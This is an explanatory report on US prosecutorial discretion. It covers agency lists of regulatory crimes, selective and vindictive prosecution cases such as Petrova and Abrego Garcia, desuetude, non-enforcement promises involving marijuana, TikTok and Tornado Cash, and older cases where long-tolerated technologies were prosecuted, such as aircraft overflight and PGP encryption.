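President Trump signed the order on May 9, 2025, and gave agencies a year to list every regulatory offense that they or the Justice Department can enforce, with the penalties for each and the state of mind it requires. Agencies must update the lists annually. The order "strongly discouraged" criminal enforcement of any offense not listed, though it exempts immigration and national security. By its own terms, it creates no rights against the government, so a defendant could not get a case dismissed just because the offense was missing from the list.

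The Department of Justice (2026) published its list of 62 regulatory crimes on April 28. It had told its components to prioritize offenses that it "has enforced, has threatened to enforce, or intends to enforce". The department also said that it mostly enforces crimes that Congress wrote and seldom creates regulatory ones. The list is therefore a poor estimate of how many regulatory crimes exist. It is more interesting as a partial guide to which ones officials might still enforce, because governments rarely publish that information.

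Other agencies' lists vary in length. Orrick's *CFPB and OCC release lists of criminal regulatory offenses* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau listed dozens of offenses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, listed one, the unauthorized disclosure or use of its confidential information, which carries up to ten years in prison. The Environmental Protection Agency's list is much broader. Liskow & Lewis' *EPA Releases Report On Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) names eleven statutes the list covers, including the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Noise Control Act. An agency has a reason to list every offense it might want to use, because omitting one makes it harder to prosecute later. If other agencies did that while the Justice Department concentrated on offenses it uses, the combined total would not be meaningful.

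Prosecutors use very few of the environmental offenses in any month. Federal prosecutors brought 16 new environmental cases in March 2026, according to TRAC's *Environment Prosecutions for March 2026*. In *Trump's EPA Claims Strong Enforcement*, Myskow and Sorg (2026) counted 61 EPA criminal cases that went through federal court in the fiscal year ending in September 2025.

The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, used the EPA's database to identify 3,001 facilities that had been in significant noncompliance with the Clean Water Act for at least three years, and 697 with high-priority air violations going back more than 34 months. Only 12% of facilities with air violations faced any enforcement action in the past year, including civil and administrative actions. Many of these violations would not support a criminal charge, but the government already has them on record,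 so a failure to detect them cannot explain why they continue.

### Scoring local ordinances for discretion

Local law affects daily life more directly than most federal regulations, since it covers noise, parking, pets and home repairs. Until recently, researchers could hardly study it nationally because cities and counties publish their ordinances on many different websites. For *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) collected the codes of 9,239 cities and counties. Their public release contains one code for each of 2,309 counties, the longer of the county's own code and its largest city's.

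They also scored the ordinances for enforcement discretion, which they define as how far a citizen's exposure to enforcement depends on "official choice rather than on the citizen's own conduct". An ordinance scores high if its vague or easily met terms cover many people and officials are free to decide whom to pursue. Rules about a city's internal business score lowest, because they expose no private person to punishment. The scores let researchers compare places on something close to what Jackson feared.

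AI models produced the scores. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, compare 10,000 ordinances in pairs and pick the one in each pair that left more discretion. They asked about each pair in both orders because a model may favor whichever text comes first. They then used a rating system designed for games to turn the results of 200,000 comparisons into a ranking, and trained a smaller model to predict an ordinance's rank from its text. They did the same for three other qualities, including how hard an ordinance is to understand.

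The smaller model's predictions for the four qualities correlated at 0.82 to 0.94 with the rankings on ordinances it had not seen. This shows that it learned to imitate GPT-5.4-nano's judgments, but not that a lawyer or a police officer would agree with them. The scores are also relative, so they can show that one ordinance leaves officials more discretion than another, but not whether either leaves too much. Peskoff and colleagues report findings about how opaque and paternalistic local laws are, but none yet about where officials have the most discretion.

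The larger limitation is that the scores measure the wording of laws, not their enforcement. A model would presumably score the "shall arrest" law in the *Castle Rock* case as leaving officers little choice, but the police there did not act on it. A vague loitering ordinance might score very high in a town where no officer has used it for thirty years. Researchers would have to match the scores with citation and arrest records to find out whether officials use the discretion the text gives them.

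### Whether prosecutors could convict anyone

It is much easier to break a law than to be convicted of breaking it. Fawbush cites sharing a Netflix password, which an aggressive prosecutor might call unauthorized access under the federal computer crime statute. No one has faced charges for it, and courts have been narrowing the statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a police sergeant who had looked up a license plate for money, partly because the government's reading of the statute would have covered "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The case is only partly reassuring, since a jury had convicted him and two lower courts had accepted the broad reading.

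Carter's 70% includes people who smoked marijuana in college thirty years ago, but the limitation period for that offense has almost certainly run out, and prosecutors would need proof anyway. Laurie Levenson of Loyola Law School told Greenberg that the 70% figure seemed to exaggerate how many people are at real risk, and that the important number is how many commit the crimes prosecutors actually look for. For Jackson's fear, the most relevant number would be the share of people who have committed a provable offense within the limitation period, but nobody appears to have measured it.

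That share is surely well below 100%, but officials can still have a great deal of power over particular people. It is probably highest among those whose work leaves a trail of signed statements, such as doctors who bill Medicare and executives who file reports with regulators. Silverglate was writing about this kind of person. A retiree with a pension and no business has much less to fear from a prosecutor looking for something to charge, even after decades of speeding.

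## Whether courts protect those singled out or those who relied on non-enforcement

A prosecutor who looks for something to charge a particular person with may find an offense that the person really committed. Even a guilty defendant can object that officials singled them out for a forbidden reason, or that officials had tolerated the conduct for so long, or so openly, that people were entitled to rely on that tolerance. American courts occasionally accept the first objection but almost never accept the second.

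### Why "others did it too" is no defense

A driver can't get out of a speeding ticket by pointing to faster cars that the officer let go. The Supreme Court used this example in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). The Court reasoned that an officer on a busy highway has to choose somehow, so the driver has no constitutional complaint even if the officer can't explain the choice. If this defense worked, police would have to ticket every speeder or none.

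The Constitution forbids officials to choose whom to enforce a law against on certain grounds, mainly race, religion and the exercise of rights such as free speech. In 1880 San Francisco made it a crime to run a laundry in a wooden building without permission from the city's supervisors. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of some 80 others. Yick Wo, who had run his laundry for 22 years, went to jail for not paying a $10 fine. The Supreme Court freed him in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) because officials had applied a neutral law "with an evil eye and an unequal hand."

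Few cases since then have had such clear numbers, and the Court has required other evidence as well. David Wayte refused to register for the draft and wrote to officials to say so. The Justice Department was prosecuting only men who reported themselves or whom others reported, and it had indicted 13 of an estimated 674,000 who had failed to register. All 13 had openly opposed registration. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Court upheld the prosecution 7–2. Wayte had to show that the government chose him because of his protest, not merely that officials knew their method would mostly catch protesters.

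*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) dealt with the other half of the claim, that officials spared similar people. Black defendants charged with selling crack in Los Angeles pointed out that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases the local federal defender's office closed in 1991. The Court held 8–1 that this did not entitle them even to see the prosecutors' files, because they had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't.

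Defendants can sometimes find people who broke the same law but weren't prosecuted. William Steele, who publicly opposed the 1970 census, refused to fill in his form, and prosecutors in Hawaii charged him and three other vocal resisters. Steele found six people who had also refused, but quietly, and had not been charged. A federal appeals court threw out his conviction in 1972. Such a search is feasible for a census on a small island but much harder in drug cases, because dealers who avoid prosecution don't publicize their crimes.

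### Retaliation for using a legal right

A vindictive prosecution claim alleges that prosecutors are punishing the defendant for using the legal system, such as by filing an appeal or suing the government. The defendant doesn't have to belong to a particular group or identify someone who wasn't prosecuted for the same conduct.

In *Blackledge v. Perry* (1974), a North Carolina prisoner convicted of a misdemeanor exercised his right to a new trial in a higher court, and the prosecutor then charged him with a felony for the same fight. The Supreme Court threw out the felony conviction without requiring proof of malice, because other defendants would be afraid to appeal if prosecutors could do this. But the Court is less suspicious of charges added before a first trial, when prosecutors may still be assessing the case. It also lets them threaten harsher charges in plea bargaining and bring those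 charges if the defendant refuses to plead guilty, as it did in Paul Hayes's forged-check case. This distinction between refusing a plea and appealing is hard to defend in principle, but without it the Court would have had to rethink plea bargaining.

| | Selective prosecution | Vindictive prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint | Officials chose this defendant on a forbidden ground | Officials charged this defendant for using a legal right |
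| Comparison with people whom officials spared | Required | Helpful but not required |
| To get government records | Some evidence of both unequal treatment and intent | Some objective evidence of retaliation |
| To get the case dismissed | Clear evidence of both | Direct proof of retaliation, or a realistic likelihood of it that the government fails to explain away |

The threshold for obtaining records is lower because the best evidence of motive is usually in the government's own files. But a defendant still needs some evidence of motive before seeing those files, and prosecutors insist on this. In October 2025 a judge told them to hand over such records to Letitia James, New York's attorney general, before she had filed her motion. In its *Notice of Reasons for Not Providing Pre-Vindictive/Selective Prosecution Motion Related Discovery* (2025), the Justice Department replied that it did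 not have to provide them until she overcame what an appeals court had called "a significant barrier." The next month another judge dismissed the case because Lindsey Halligan, the US attorney who brought it, had not been lawfully appointed, so James's complaint was left undecided.

### The frog embryos

Kseniia Petrova's case illustrates what counts as "some evidence." Petrova, a Russian researcher at Harvard Medical School, flew from Paris to Boston on February 16, 2025, with undeclared samples of frog embryos for her work. The cells were dead and preserved in formalin. A customs officer canceled her visa on the spot (Dein, 2026, *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Defendant’s Motion to Compel Discovery*). Officials refused her request to return to France, where she had a valid visa, and put her in immigration detention. She had told them she feared returning to Russia because she had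 protested against the invasion of Ukraine.

Customs officers normally confiscate undeclared samples and sometimes impose a fine. The agency's public guidance lists civil penalties of up to $1,000 for a first offense involving small amounts of prohibited farm products. The officers in Boston did not write Petrova up for failing to declare something. Smuggling, by contrast, is a felony with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. A former government lawyer with 35 years in customs law said he had never seen a smuggling charge brought months after an incident like hers.

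The order of events helped Petrova most. She sued over her detention on February 23, and on April 22, before anyone had charged her with a crime, a federal court in Vermont scheduled a hearing for May 14. On May 2 the headquarters of Homeland Security Investigations, the immigration department's criminal investigators, asked its Massachusetts office to open a case against her, and on May 12 prosecutors filed a smuggling complaint. The government then argued that the criminal case had made her lawsuit pointless, and offered to resolve the charges if she left the country and stayed away for five years. She let the offer lapse on June 24, and the next day a grand jury indicted her, with two extra counts for concealment and a false statement. Meanwhile, the US attorney, Leah Foley, had said in a video about the case that the law had no "carveout for educated individuals with a pedigree."

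Dein, a magistrate judge, ruled on April 1, 2026, that all this was some evidence of both vindictive and selective prosecution, and ordered the government to produce records. On selective prosecution, the two sides mainly disagreed about whom to compare with Petrova. The government wanted to compare her only with travelers who had texted coworkers beforehand, hidden frog embryos or research samples in two bags, and first told an officer that they had no biological materials. Dein found that too narrow. A comparison that exact would defeat almost any claim, since nobody else will have done quite the same thing. But the government had a point that lying to an officer is a normal reason to treat one traveler more harshly than another. Dein left the final comparison for a later stage.

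The case never reached that stage. Later in April, the Vermont court held that the officer had no authority to cancel the visa over the embryos, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Officer improperly canceled visa of Harvard scholar charged with frog embryo smuggling* (2026). Prosecutors kept fighting the disclosure order, and in *Government's Reply to Defendant's Response* (2026), the Justice Department accused Petrova of speculating about their motives. The district judge also found that she had met the threshold. On the evening of November 3, prosecutors dropped the case rather than turn over the records, according to Schumer's *The Justice Department's Abandoned Frog Embryo Smuggling Case* (2026). In the motion, Foley gave the cost of continuing as the reason and called the claims of vindictive and selective prosecution "meritless", according to the Associated Press's *Scientist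 who brought frog embryos to Boston for cancer research is cleared* (2026). The judge dismissed the charges the next day.

The main change since 2025 was that the government now had to show its files. Foley may have believed that a trial over frog cells was not worth the money, but a trial would have cost about as much in 2025. Petrova was cleared after four months in detention and almost a year and a half under criminal charges. The public still doesn't know why investigators at headquarters took an interest in her.

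### Abrego Garcia, Smartmatic and the Southern Poverty Law Center

In May 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee, Waverly Crenshaw, had gone further and dismissed the indictment of Kilmar Abrego Garcia. The government had deported Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake in March 2025, and he sued. Investigators had a file on him from a 2022 traffic stop, and on April 1 they closed it because he had left the country. On April 10 the Supreme Court largely upheld an order that the government facilitate his return, and a week later investigators reopened the file. A grand jury indicted him on May 21 for transporting undocumented immigrants, and the government then brought him back to face the charges.

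The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) opens with Jackson's warning about choosing the person before the crime, and adds, "That is the situation here." Judge Crenshaw relied on the dates and on a television interview in which Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, linked the investigation to a judge's questions about the deportation. Crenshaw did not find actual vindictiveness, which in his circuit requires something close to a confession. But he found the evidence strong enough to presume it, so the government had to give an objective explanation.

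Prosecutors said they had found new evidence, chiefly a witness who said he had paid Abrego Garcia to drive migrants. Crenshaw replied that evidence counts as new only if the government couldn't have found it earlier with reasonable effort and it explains the change of plan. Investigators could have interviewed this witness earlier, and his account did not explain why officials had first wanted to deport Abrego Garcia without prosecuting him and then wanted the reverse. Neither Blanche nor the deputy who had supervised the case from Washington testified. The ruling did not depend on whether Abrego Garcia was guilty.

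Techdirt's *Judge Dismisses Charges Against Kilmar Abrego Garcia* (2026) called the decision a "legal unicorn", and it may be overturned. Loller's *Justice Department pushes to revive criminal case against Kilmar Abrego Garcia* (2026) reported in August that the government had asked an appeals court to reinstate the charges. If the appeals court accepts a looser meaning of "new evidence", prosecutors could answer most such claims by reinvestigating and finding something.

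Smartmatic, a maker of voting machines, has reached the first threshold in claiming vindictive prosecution. Prosecutors charged several of its executives in 2024 with bribing an election official in the Philippines, and added the company as a defendant in October 2025. By then, allies of President Trump had spent years falsely accusing it of helping to rig the 2020 election. In late October 2026, a judge found some evidence that the prosecution was vindictive and decided to review documents on how the government decided to charge, according to MLex's *Smartmatic vindictiveness claim against US government backed by evidence, judge says*. The previous administration brought the bribery charges against the executives, which makes it harder to argue that the whole case was revenge.

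In April 2026, prosecutors charged the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that tracks extremists, with defrauding donors and deceiving banks by secretly paying informants inside extremist groups. The group argued that this was retaliation for its speech. Judge Emily Marks denied its motion on August 7 because it had not produced some evidence of the essential elements of its claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Southern Poverty Law Center*. All Rise News' *SPLC's setback* objects that Marks never mentioned a whistleblower's report about the case. It also quotes a letter in which Representative Jamie Raskin says the indictment was rushed despite serious doubts about the evidence. O'Neil's (2026) *Judge Rejects Leftist Group's Motion to Sever Its Case From Former CFO* reports that the trial is now due to start on February 1.

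Judges differ, and these judges were applying the precedents of different circuits, but the facts also differed. Petrova and Abrego Garcia each took one identifiable legal step, and officials changed course within days or weeks of a court's response to it. The Southern Poverty Law Center had been criticizing conservatives for decades, so the timing of an indictment could show little about whether that criticism prompted it.

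### How often the defense works

Schumer counts at least four defendants in Trump's second term who have made the initial showing of vindictive prosecution. That is a tiny number compared with the tens of thousands of people federal prosecutors charge each year, though most of those people have no such complaint.

Many defendants with plausible complaints have lost. LaMonica McIver, a member of Congress charged after a clash with immigration officers in Newark, argued both selective enforcement and vindictive prosecution, and the judge rejected both arguments (FindLaw, *United States of America v. LaMonica McIver*). Trump had earlier tried the same defense when he faced charges over the 2020 election, and the judge found no evidence of vindictiveness (The Washington Times, 2025).

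Protect Democracy's *Tracking retaliatory use of arrests, prosecutions, and investigations by the Trump administration* had 36 entries by the end of July 2026, and the group concludes that most of the criminal cases against the president's opponents have failed. It is an advocacy group that decides for itself what counts as retaliation, but many of the failures are a matter of record. Other safeguards caused a good share of them. Two grand juries refused to indict James again after the first case collapsed. In Chicago, a judge denied records to a group of protesters who suspected a political motive. The government later dropped their case after prosecutors' improper conduct with the grand jury came to light, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Drops Charges Against Chicago-Area Anti-ICE Protesters*. Salky (2026), in *Criminal Case Tracker Observations on Year One*, found that juries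 acquitted in 10 of 13 trials of people accused of assaulting or interfering with immigration agents.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that in June 2026 a state judge in Georgia threw out charges against three activists because the attorney general's decision to bring them appeared to be "political".

The claims seem to be a real check on careless officials. In the two best-documented cases, investigators acted soon after the government suffered a setback in court, and senior officials talked about it in public. A prosecutor who waited six months, said nothing and had a local agent open the file would be much harder to catch. The claims also depend on good lawyers and a defendant willing to hold out, and most federal defendants plead guilty. So the claims are better described as exceptions than as routine protection, although orders to disclose records have had more force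 than the rare dismissals suggest.

### Laws that nobody has enforced for decades

Neither claim helps a person prosecuted, without any improper motive, for something that everyone had been doing openly for years. The doctrine of desuetude would help, because it holds that a law can lose its force through long and open non-enforcement. Roman lawyers recognized it, and Scottish courts can still apply it to acts of the old Scottish parliament, but nearly all American courts reject it.

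The Supreme Court rejected desuetude, the idea that a law lapses through long disuse, in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953). Laws from 1872 and 1873 made it a crime for restaurants in Washington to turn away customers because of their race, but officials had ignored them for generations. When a cafeteria refused to serve the civil rights leader Mary Church Terrell and her companions in 1950, the city prosecuted it. The Court let the case go ahead because only a legislature can repeal a law. Desuetude would have helped keep the city's restaurants segregated. Massachusetts' highest court took the same view of a much less attractive law in 1983, when it upheld a conviction for adultery.

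West Virginia is the main exception. In *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992), a lawyer faced discipline for using the threat of prosecution to recover embezzled money. The state's highest court held that the old statute against making such bargains had lapsed. Its test has three parts:

- The law must forbid something that is wrong only because the law says so, which rules out crimes like theft and assault.
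- People must have broken it openly and pervasively for a long time.
- Officials must have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

Speeding meets the first two conditions but fails the third, a conspicuous policy of non-enforcement, because police write tickets every day. A new technology will usually fail the second, because a practice that is five or ten years old has not gone on for a long time. It may also fail the third, because an agency that has not yet addressed a subject has no policy on it.

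The best argument for desuetude is that an unenforced law can be hard to challenge. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879 but almost never prosecuted anyone for it. When married couples and their doctor challenged the ban, the Supreme Court dismissed their case in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961) because they faced no real threat of prosecution. A few months later, Estelle Griswold and a colleague opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, and police arrested them within days. The Court struck down the ban in 1965, but people who had relied on its non-enforcement had to risk a conviction to find out whether it was valid.

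### Promises not to prosecute

Courts will sometimes hold the government to an official statement that conduct is legal, which is more definite than silence. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and Ohio then convicted them for refusing. The Supreme Court called this entrapment. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Court held that a company accused of polluting a river should have had the chance to show that official regulations had misled it about what the statute covered.

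A promise not to enforce the law differs from an assurance that conduct is legal, because it concedes that the conduct is illegal. Zachary Price's *Reliance on Nonenforcement* (2017) examines how courts treat the two kinds of assurance and largely defends treating them differently. If promises of nonenforcement bound later officials, a president could in effect repeal a statute by announcing that nobody would apply it, but the Constitution leaves repeal to Congress. Price acknowledges that federal marijuana and immigration policies invited many people with little legal knowledge to take serious risks. A shop owner may not see much difference between being told that a sale is legal and being told that it won't be prosecuted.

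In October 2009 the Justice Department told US attorneys not to focus on people who clearly complied with state medical marijuana laws. Medical marijuana businesses opened across Montana, and in March 2011 federal agents raided them. A federal judge rejected growers' argument that they had relied on the policy, which explicitly stated that it did not legalize marijuana or provide a defense. One of the growers, Chris Williams, got five years in prison.

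Such promises are weaker than they look, because the usual five-year limitation period is longer than a presidential term. An act committed on the first day of a term can still be prosecuted for a year after the term ends, and one committed on the last day can be prosecuted throughout the next term.

A legislature can give firmer protection. Since December 2014, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that defendants who had fully complied with state law could use this ban to stop their prosecutions. But the court warned that Congress could restore the funding at any time, and that prosecutors could then bring charges for earlier conduct still within the limitation period.

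Courts have also given some weight to reliance when an agency changes a policy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending DACA, which protects immigrants who came to the country as children, partly because officials had not considered how many people had made major life decisions in reliance on the program. But DACA went beyond non-enforcement, since it also came with work permits and other benefits. And the Court required only that officials consider reliance before ending the program.

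An official who promises not to prosecute gives up only the government's claim, so private plaintiffs can still sue. While the Justice Department was leaving Colorado's marijuana industry alone, a couple sued the growers next door under the federal racketeering law, which lets people sue over business or property losses. They claimed that the smell and the illegal business had lowered the value of their land. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed in *Safe Streets Alliance v. Hickenlooper* (2017). A jury found for the growers the next year, but a defendant who wins still has to pay for the trial.

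### TikTok

The most valuable recent promise of non-enforcement went to app stores and hosting companies that could afford excellent lawyers. A law passed in April 2024 barred them from carrying TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. On January 20, President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the order repeatedly over the next year.

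The law sets the penalty at up to $5,000 for each user, and TikTok claimed 170 million users in the United States. The theoretical maximum was

$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion

for a single company that kept the app available to all of them. Apple and Google did not restore TikTok to their stores until February 13, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had written to them. The letters, which became public that July, told the companies that they had not violated the law and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them.

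That wording combines the two kinds of assurance and is probably as strong as such a promise can be. The companies can argue that the government's chief lawyer told them their conduct was legal, as the commission told the witnesses in *Raley*. They also don't face private suits under the law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. But reliance has to be reasonable, and the Supreme Court had just upheld the law, whose text allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already well under way. A later attorney general could also argue that nobody can waive penalties in advance for conduct that Congress has forbidden. No court has ruled on the question.

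ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture with Oracle and other investors in January 2026, and Trump had already declared that this would count as a sale. A valid sale ends the ban but does not erase violations from the year before. Under the usual five-year limit on civil penalties, the government can seek penalties for the first of those violations until January 2030, a year after the next president takes office. A future administration seems very unlikely to ask Apple for hundreds of billions of dollars, but one that wanted something else from Apple might find the threat useful.

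### Security researchers

People who look for flaws in companies' software often have to do things that the federal computer crime statute arguably forbids. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. It doesn't cover someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet. Prosecutors have to consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the statute.

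The policy survived the change of administration in January 2025, which suggests that both parties value the work. But it only instructs federal prosecutors. The department's manual gives defendants no enforceable rights, states have their own computer crime laws, and the federal statute lets companies sue over losses of $5,000 or more.

In August 2024 the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued a researcher, David Leroy Ross, who had shown reporters that data stolen from the city included people's personal information. The mayor had said the data was unusable. The city got a temporary order against Ross and then settled in return for limits on what he could share. The city didn't sue under the federal statute, and the Justice Department's policy could not protect him.

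Belgium protects security researchers through legislation. Since 2023, a researcher who breaks into a system there without permission commits no crime if they meet certain conditions, including reporting the flaw promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity center, doing no more than necessary, and not publishing without consent. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025. These laws set more conditions for researchers than the American policy does, but a minister can't withdraw them simply by changing policy.

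### The digital-assets memo and Roman Storm

In an April 2025 memo to prosecutors titled "Ending Regulation by Prosecution," Blanche disbanded the department's cryptocurrency enforcement team. He also told prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges, wallets and mixing services for what their users did, or for unwitting violations of regulations. A mixing service pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell whose is whose. Some customers use one for privacy and others to launder money.

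Roman Storm, a founder of the mixing service Tornado Cash, was then awaiting trial in New York. Prosecutors had charged him in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The memo seemed to apply to his case, but after a review, prosecutors dropped only the part of the licensing charge that concerned failure to register. They kept the part about transmitting money he knew came from crime, which does not depend on registration. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on that charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two.

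Two weeks later a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, told a cryptocurrency conference that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that if software is truly decentralized and its developers never control users' money, the department would not bring new charges against them like the one Storm had just been convicted of. The department did not drop Storm's case, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges. The developers of another mixing service, Samourai Wallet, had pleaded guilty a week before Storm's conviction, and in November 2025 they received prison sentences of five and four years.

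Prosecutors could defend all of this as consistent with the memo, which did not excuse people who knowingly moved criminal money. But almost any popular mixing service will handle some criminal money, and its developers will read about it in the news, so the exception could cover most of what the memo appeared to protect. Storm launched Tornado Cash in 2019, so he could not claim to have relied on a memo from 2025. A developer who starts now can at least cite Galeotti's speech, but the statute hasn't changed, and a later administration that disagrees will have five years from the last transaction to bring charges.

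## How long-tolerated uses of new technology came to be prosecuted or sued

Roman Storm's mixing service had been running for four years when prosecutors charged him. Others have used a new technology for much longer, in ways an older law seemed to forbid, before anyone took them to court. The tripwire effect is the sudden application of a written law to a practice long left alone, once the practice crosses some threshold. The term describes a pattern, not a legal doctrine. No statute defines the threshold, no judge asks whether a defendant crossed it, and people usually learn where it was only afterwards. Legal challenges of this kind have arisen in the United States over aircraft, encryption software, websites, file sharing and biometric scans, though some fit the description better than others.

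### Aircraft over private land

An old common-law maxim held that whoever owned the soil also owned everything above it, up to the heavens. Taken literally, it made every flight over someone else's land a trespass. Lawyers noticed this after the first hot-air balloon flight in 1783, and some cited balloons as an example of an injury too trivial for a court to remedy. Huebert (2010), reviewing the legal historian Stuart Banner's book *Who Owns the Sky?*, reports that apparently nobody ever sued a balloonist just for flying over. A New York gardener won $90 from a balloonist in 1822, but for vegetables that the balloonist and a crowd of onlookers ruined when he landed.

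The law may never have been as strict as the maxim. Claeys argues in *On the Use and Abuse of Overflight Column Doctrine* that sensible judges used the maxim as a rule of thumb. They applied it to overhanging buildings and branches, but a Pennsylvania judge held in 1867 that a landowner near a coal-burning flour mill was entitled only to as much clean air as his health, comfort and property required. If Claeys is right, flying was less clearly illegal than people now assume.

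Landowners tolerated balloons for well over a century, but airplanes were noisier and came more often. In 1922 a Pennsylvania court acquitted a pilot of criminal trespass, mainly because he could not have known that the landowner objected. Before most landowners took action, many states adopted a uniform law that gave pilots a right to fly through privately owned air, and Congress opened the air above minimum safe altitudes to the public, beginning with the Air Commerce Act of 1926. In 1936 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by landowners near a California airport who had not shown any actual harm.

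Thomas and Tinie Causby raised chickens on 2.8 acres near the end of a runway in Greensboro, North Carolina. In May 1942, the military began flying bombers and fighters from the runway, and planes on the approved landing path passed 67 feet above the Causbys' house. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the noise and landing lights kept the family awake, and as many as ten frightened chickens a day killed themselves by flying into the walls. The Causbys lost about 150 birds and gave up the business. They sued for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, and won. The government appealed because it feared similar claims around other military airfields, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

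In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court ruled 5–2 that the old maxim that a landowner owns the sky above "has no place in the modern world", since it would expose every transcontinental flight to countless lawsuits. But the Court also held that flights amount to a taking of land if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with its use. It sent the case back because the lower court had not specified what the government had taken. In *Causby v. United States* (1948), Judge Whitaker defined this as the right to fly between 83 feet, the height of the landing path, and 365 feet, which was 300 feet above the Causbys' tallest tree. The government had stopped using that right by then, and the family received $1,435 plus interest.

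Ordinary flying has been clearly legal ever since, and landowners still have rights to the air they can use. The Court declined to say how high those rights extend. This mattered little while most aircraft stayed hundreds of feet up, but drones have made it important again. Skorup proposes that the law presume a fixed altitude at which private rights end.

### Phil Zimmermann's encryption program

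Until the mid-1990s, federal regulations classed most software that could keep messages secret as a munition. Exporting it required the State Department's permission, as the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) explains. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, put the maximum penalty for a violation at ten years in prison and a $1 million fine (*Dubois' correspondence*).

Officials did enforce this export law against companies. According to Garfinkel's *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*, RSA Data Security, which licensed an important encryption patent, could not sell its best products abroad. The government had been relaxing the rules since 1983, and in 1992 it eased exports of mass-market programs with fairly weak encryption. But nobody had tested whether a person who gave software away on the Internet was exporting it.

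Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, in June 1991. He hurried because a Senate bill contained a nonbinding statement that communications systems should let the government read messages when the law authorized it. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he told the Internet Hall of Fame. He gave the program to friends, one of whom posted it online, and the government took no action for about twenty months.

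In September 1992 Zimmermann and a group of volunteers released a second version in ten languages, with much stronger encryption. Zimmermann (2001) recalls that Customs took an interest shortly afterwards. Agents visited him in February 1993. Reason's *Code Blues* (1994) reported that under the then-current interpretation of the regulations, merely posting such software counted as exporting it. A grand jury in San Jose began to investigate. *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* says that customs officers also detained him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and questioned him without his lawyer.

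Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the Internet himself. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he admits that he wanted it to spread worldwide but could not say so at the time, because that would have helped prosecutors prove intent. He also told the Internet Hall of Fame that he was "quite guilty", because he had worked on the second version with programmers in other countries. So the case against him may have been stronger than his supporters believed.

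Prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann PGP investigation on January 11, 1996. They gave no reasons and warned against inferring any change of policy, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). In a mailing-list post, McCullagh (1996) quoted one of the prosecutors, William Keane, as telling The Wall Street Journal, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export."

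The written law first became clearer, and it became stricter on the point that mattered to Zimmermann. In November 1996, the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) took nonmilitary encryption off the munitions list and gave the Commerce Department control of it. But the memorandum also directed that posting encryption code online count as exporting it, unless the person took adequate precautions to keep it from going abroad.

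This rule was awkward to defend because the government had let people export a book containing encryption code, but refused to let a programmer named Phil Karn export essentially the same code on a floppy disk. MIT Press highlighted the inconsistency in 1995 by printing all of PGP's code in a book, in a font that scanners could read. Another programmer, Daniel Bernstein, sued. In 1999 an appeals court panel held that the licensing rules violated freedom of speech, but the full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

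In January 2000 the government largely gave up restricting encryption exports. New rules, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), let companies sell encryption of any strength to almost any private customer abroad after a technical review, except in seven countries. Anyone could post free, public encryption source code after telling the government where to find it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the final rules loosened controls more than the first proposal had, after criticism from companies and privacy groups. Commercial pressure probably mattered more than Zimmermann's case, which had made PGP famous. The commerce secretary described the change as an adjustment to the marketplace that American companies faced overseas.

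### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access certain computers "without authorization", or to obtain information by exceeding the access one has. At first it covered mainly the computers of banks and the federal government, but Congress widened it until it covered practically every computer on the Internet. Since 1994, companies have also been able to sue under it.

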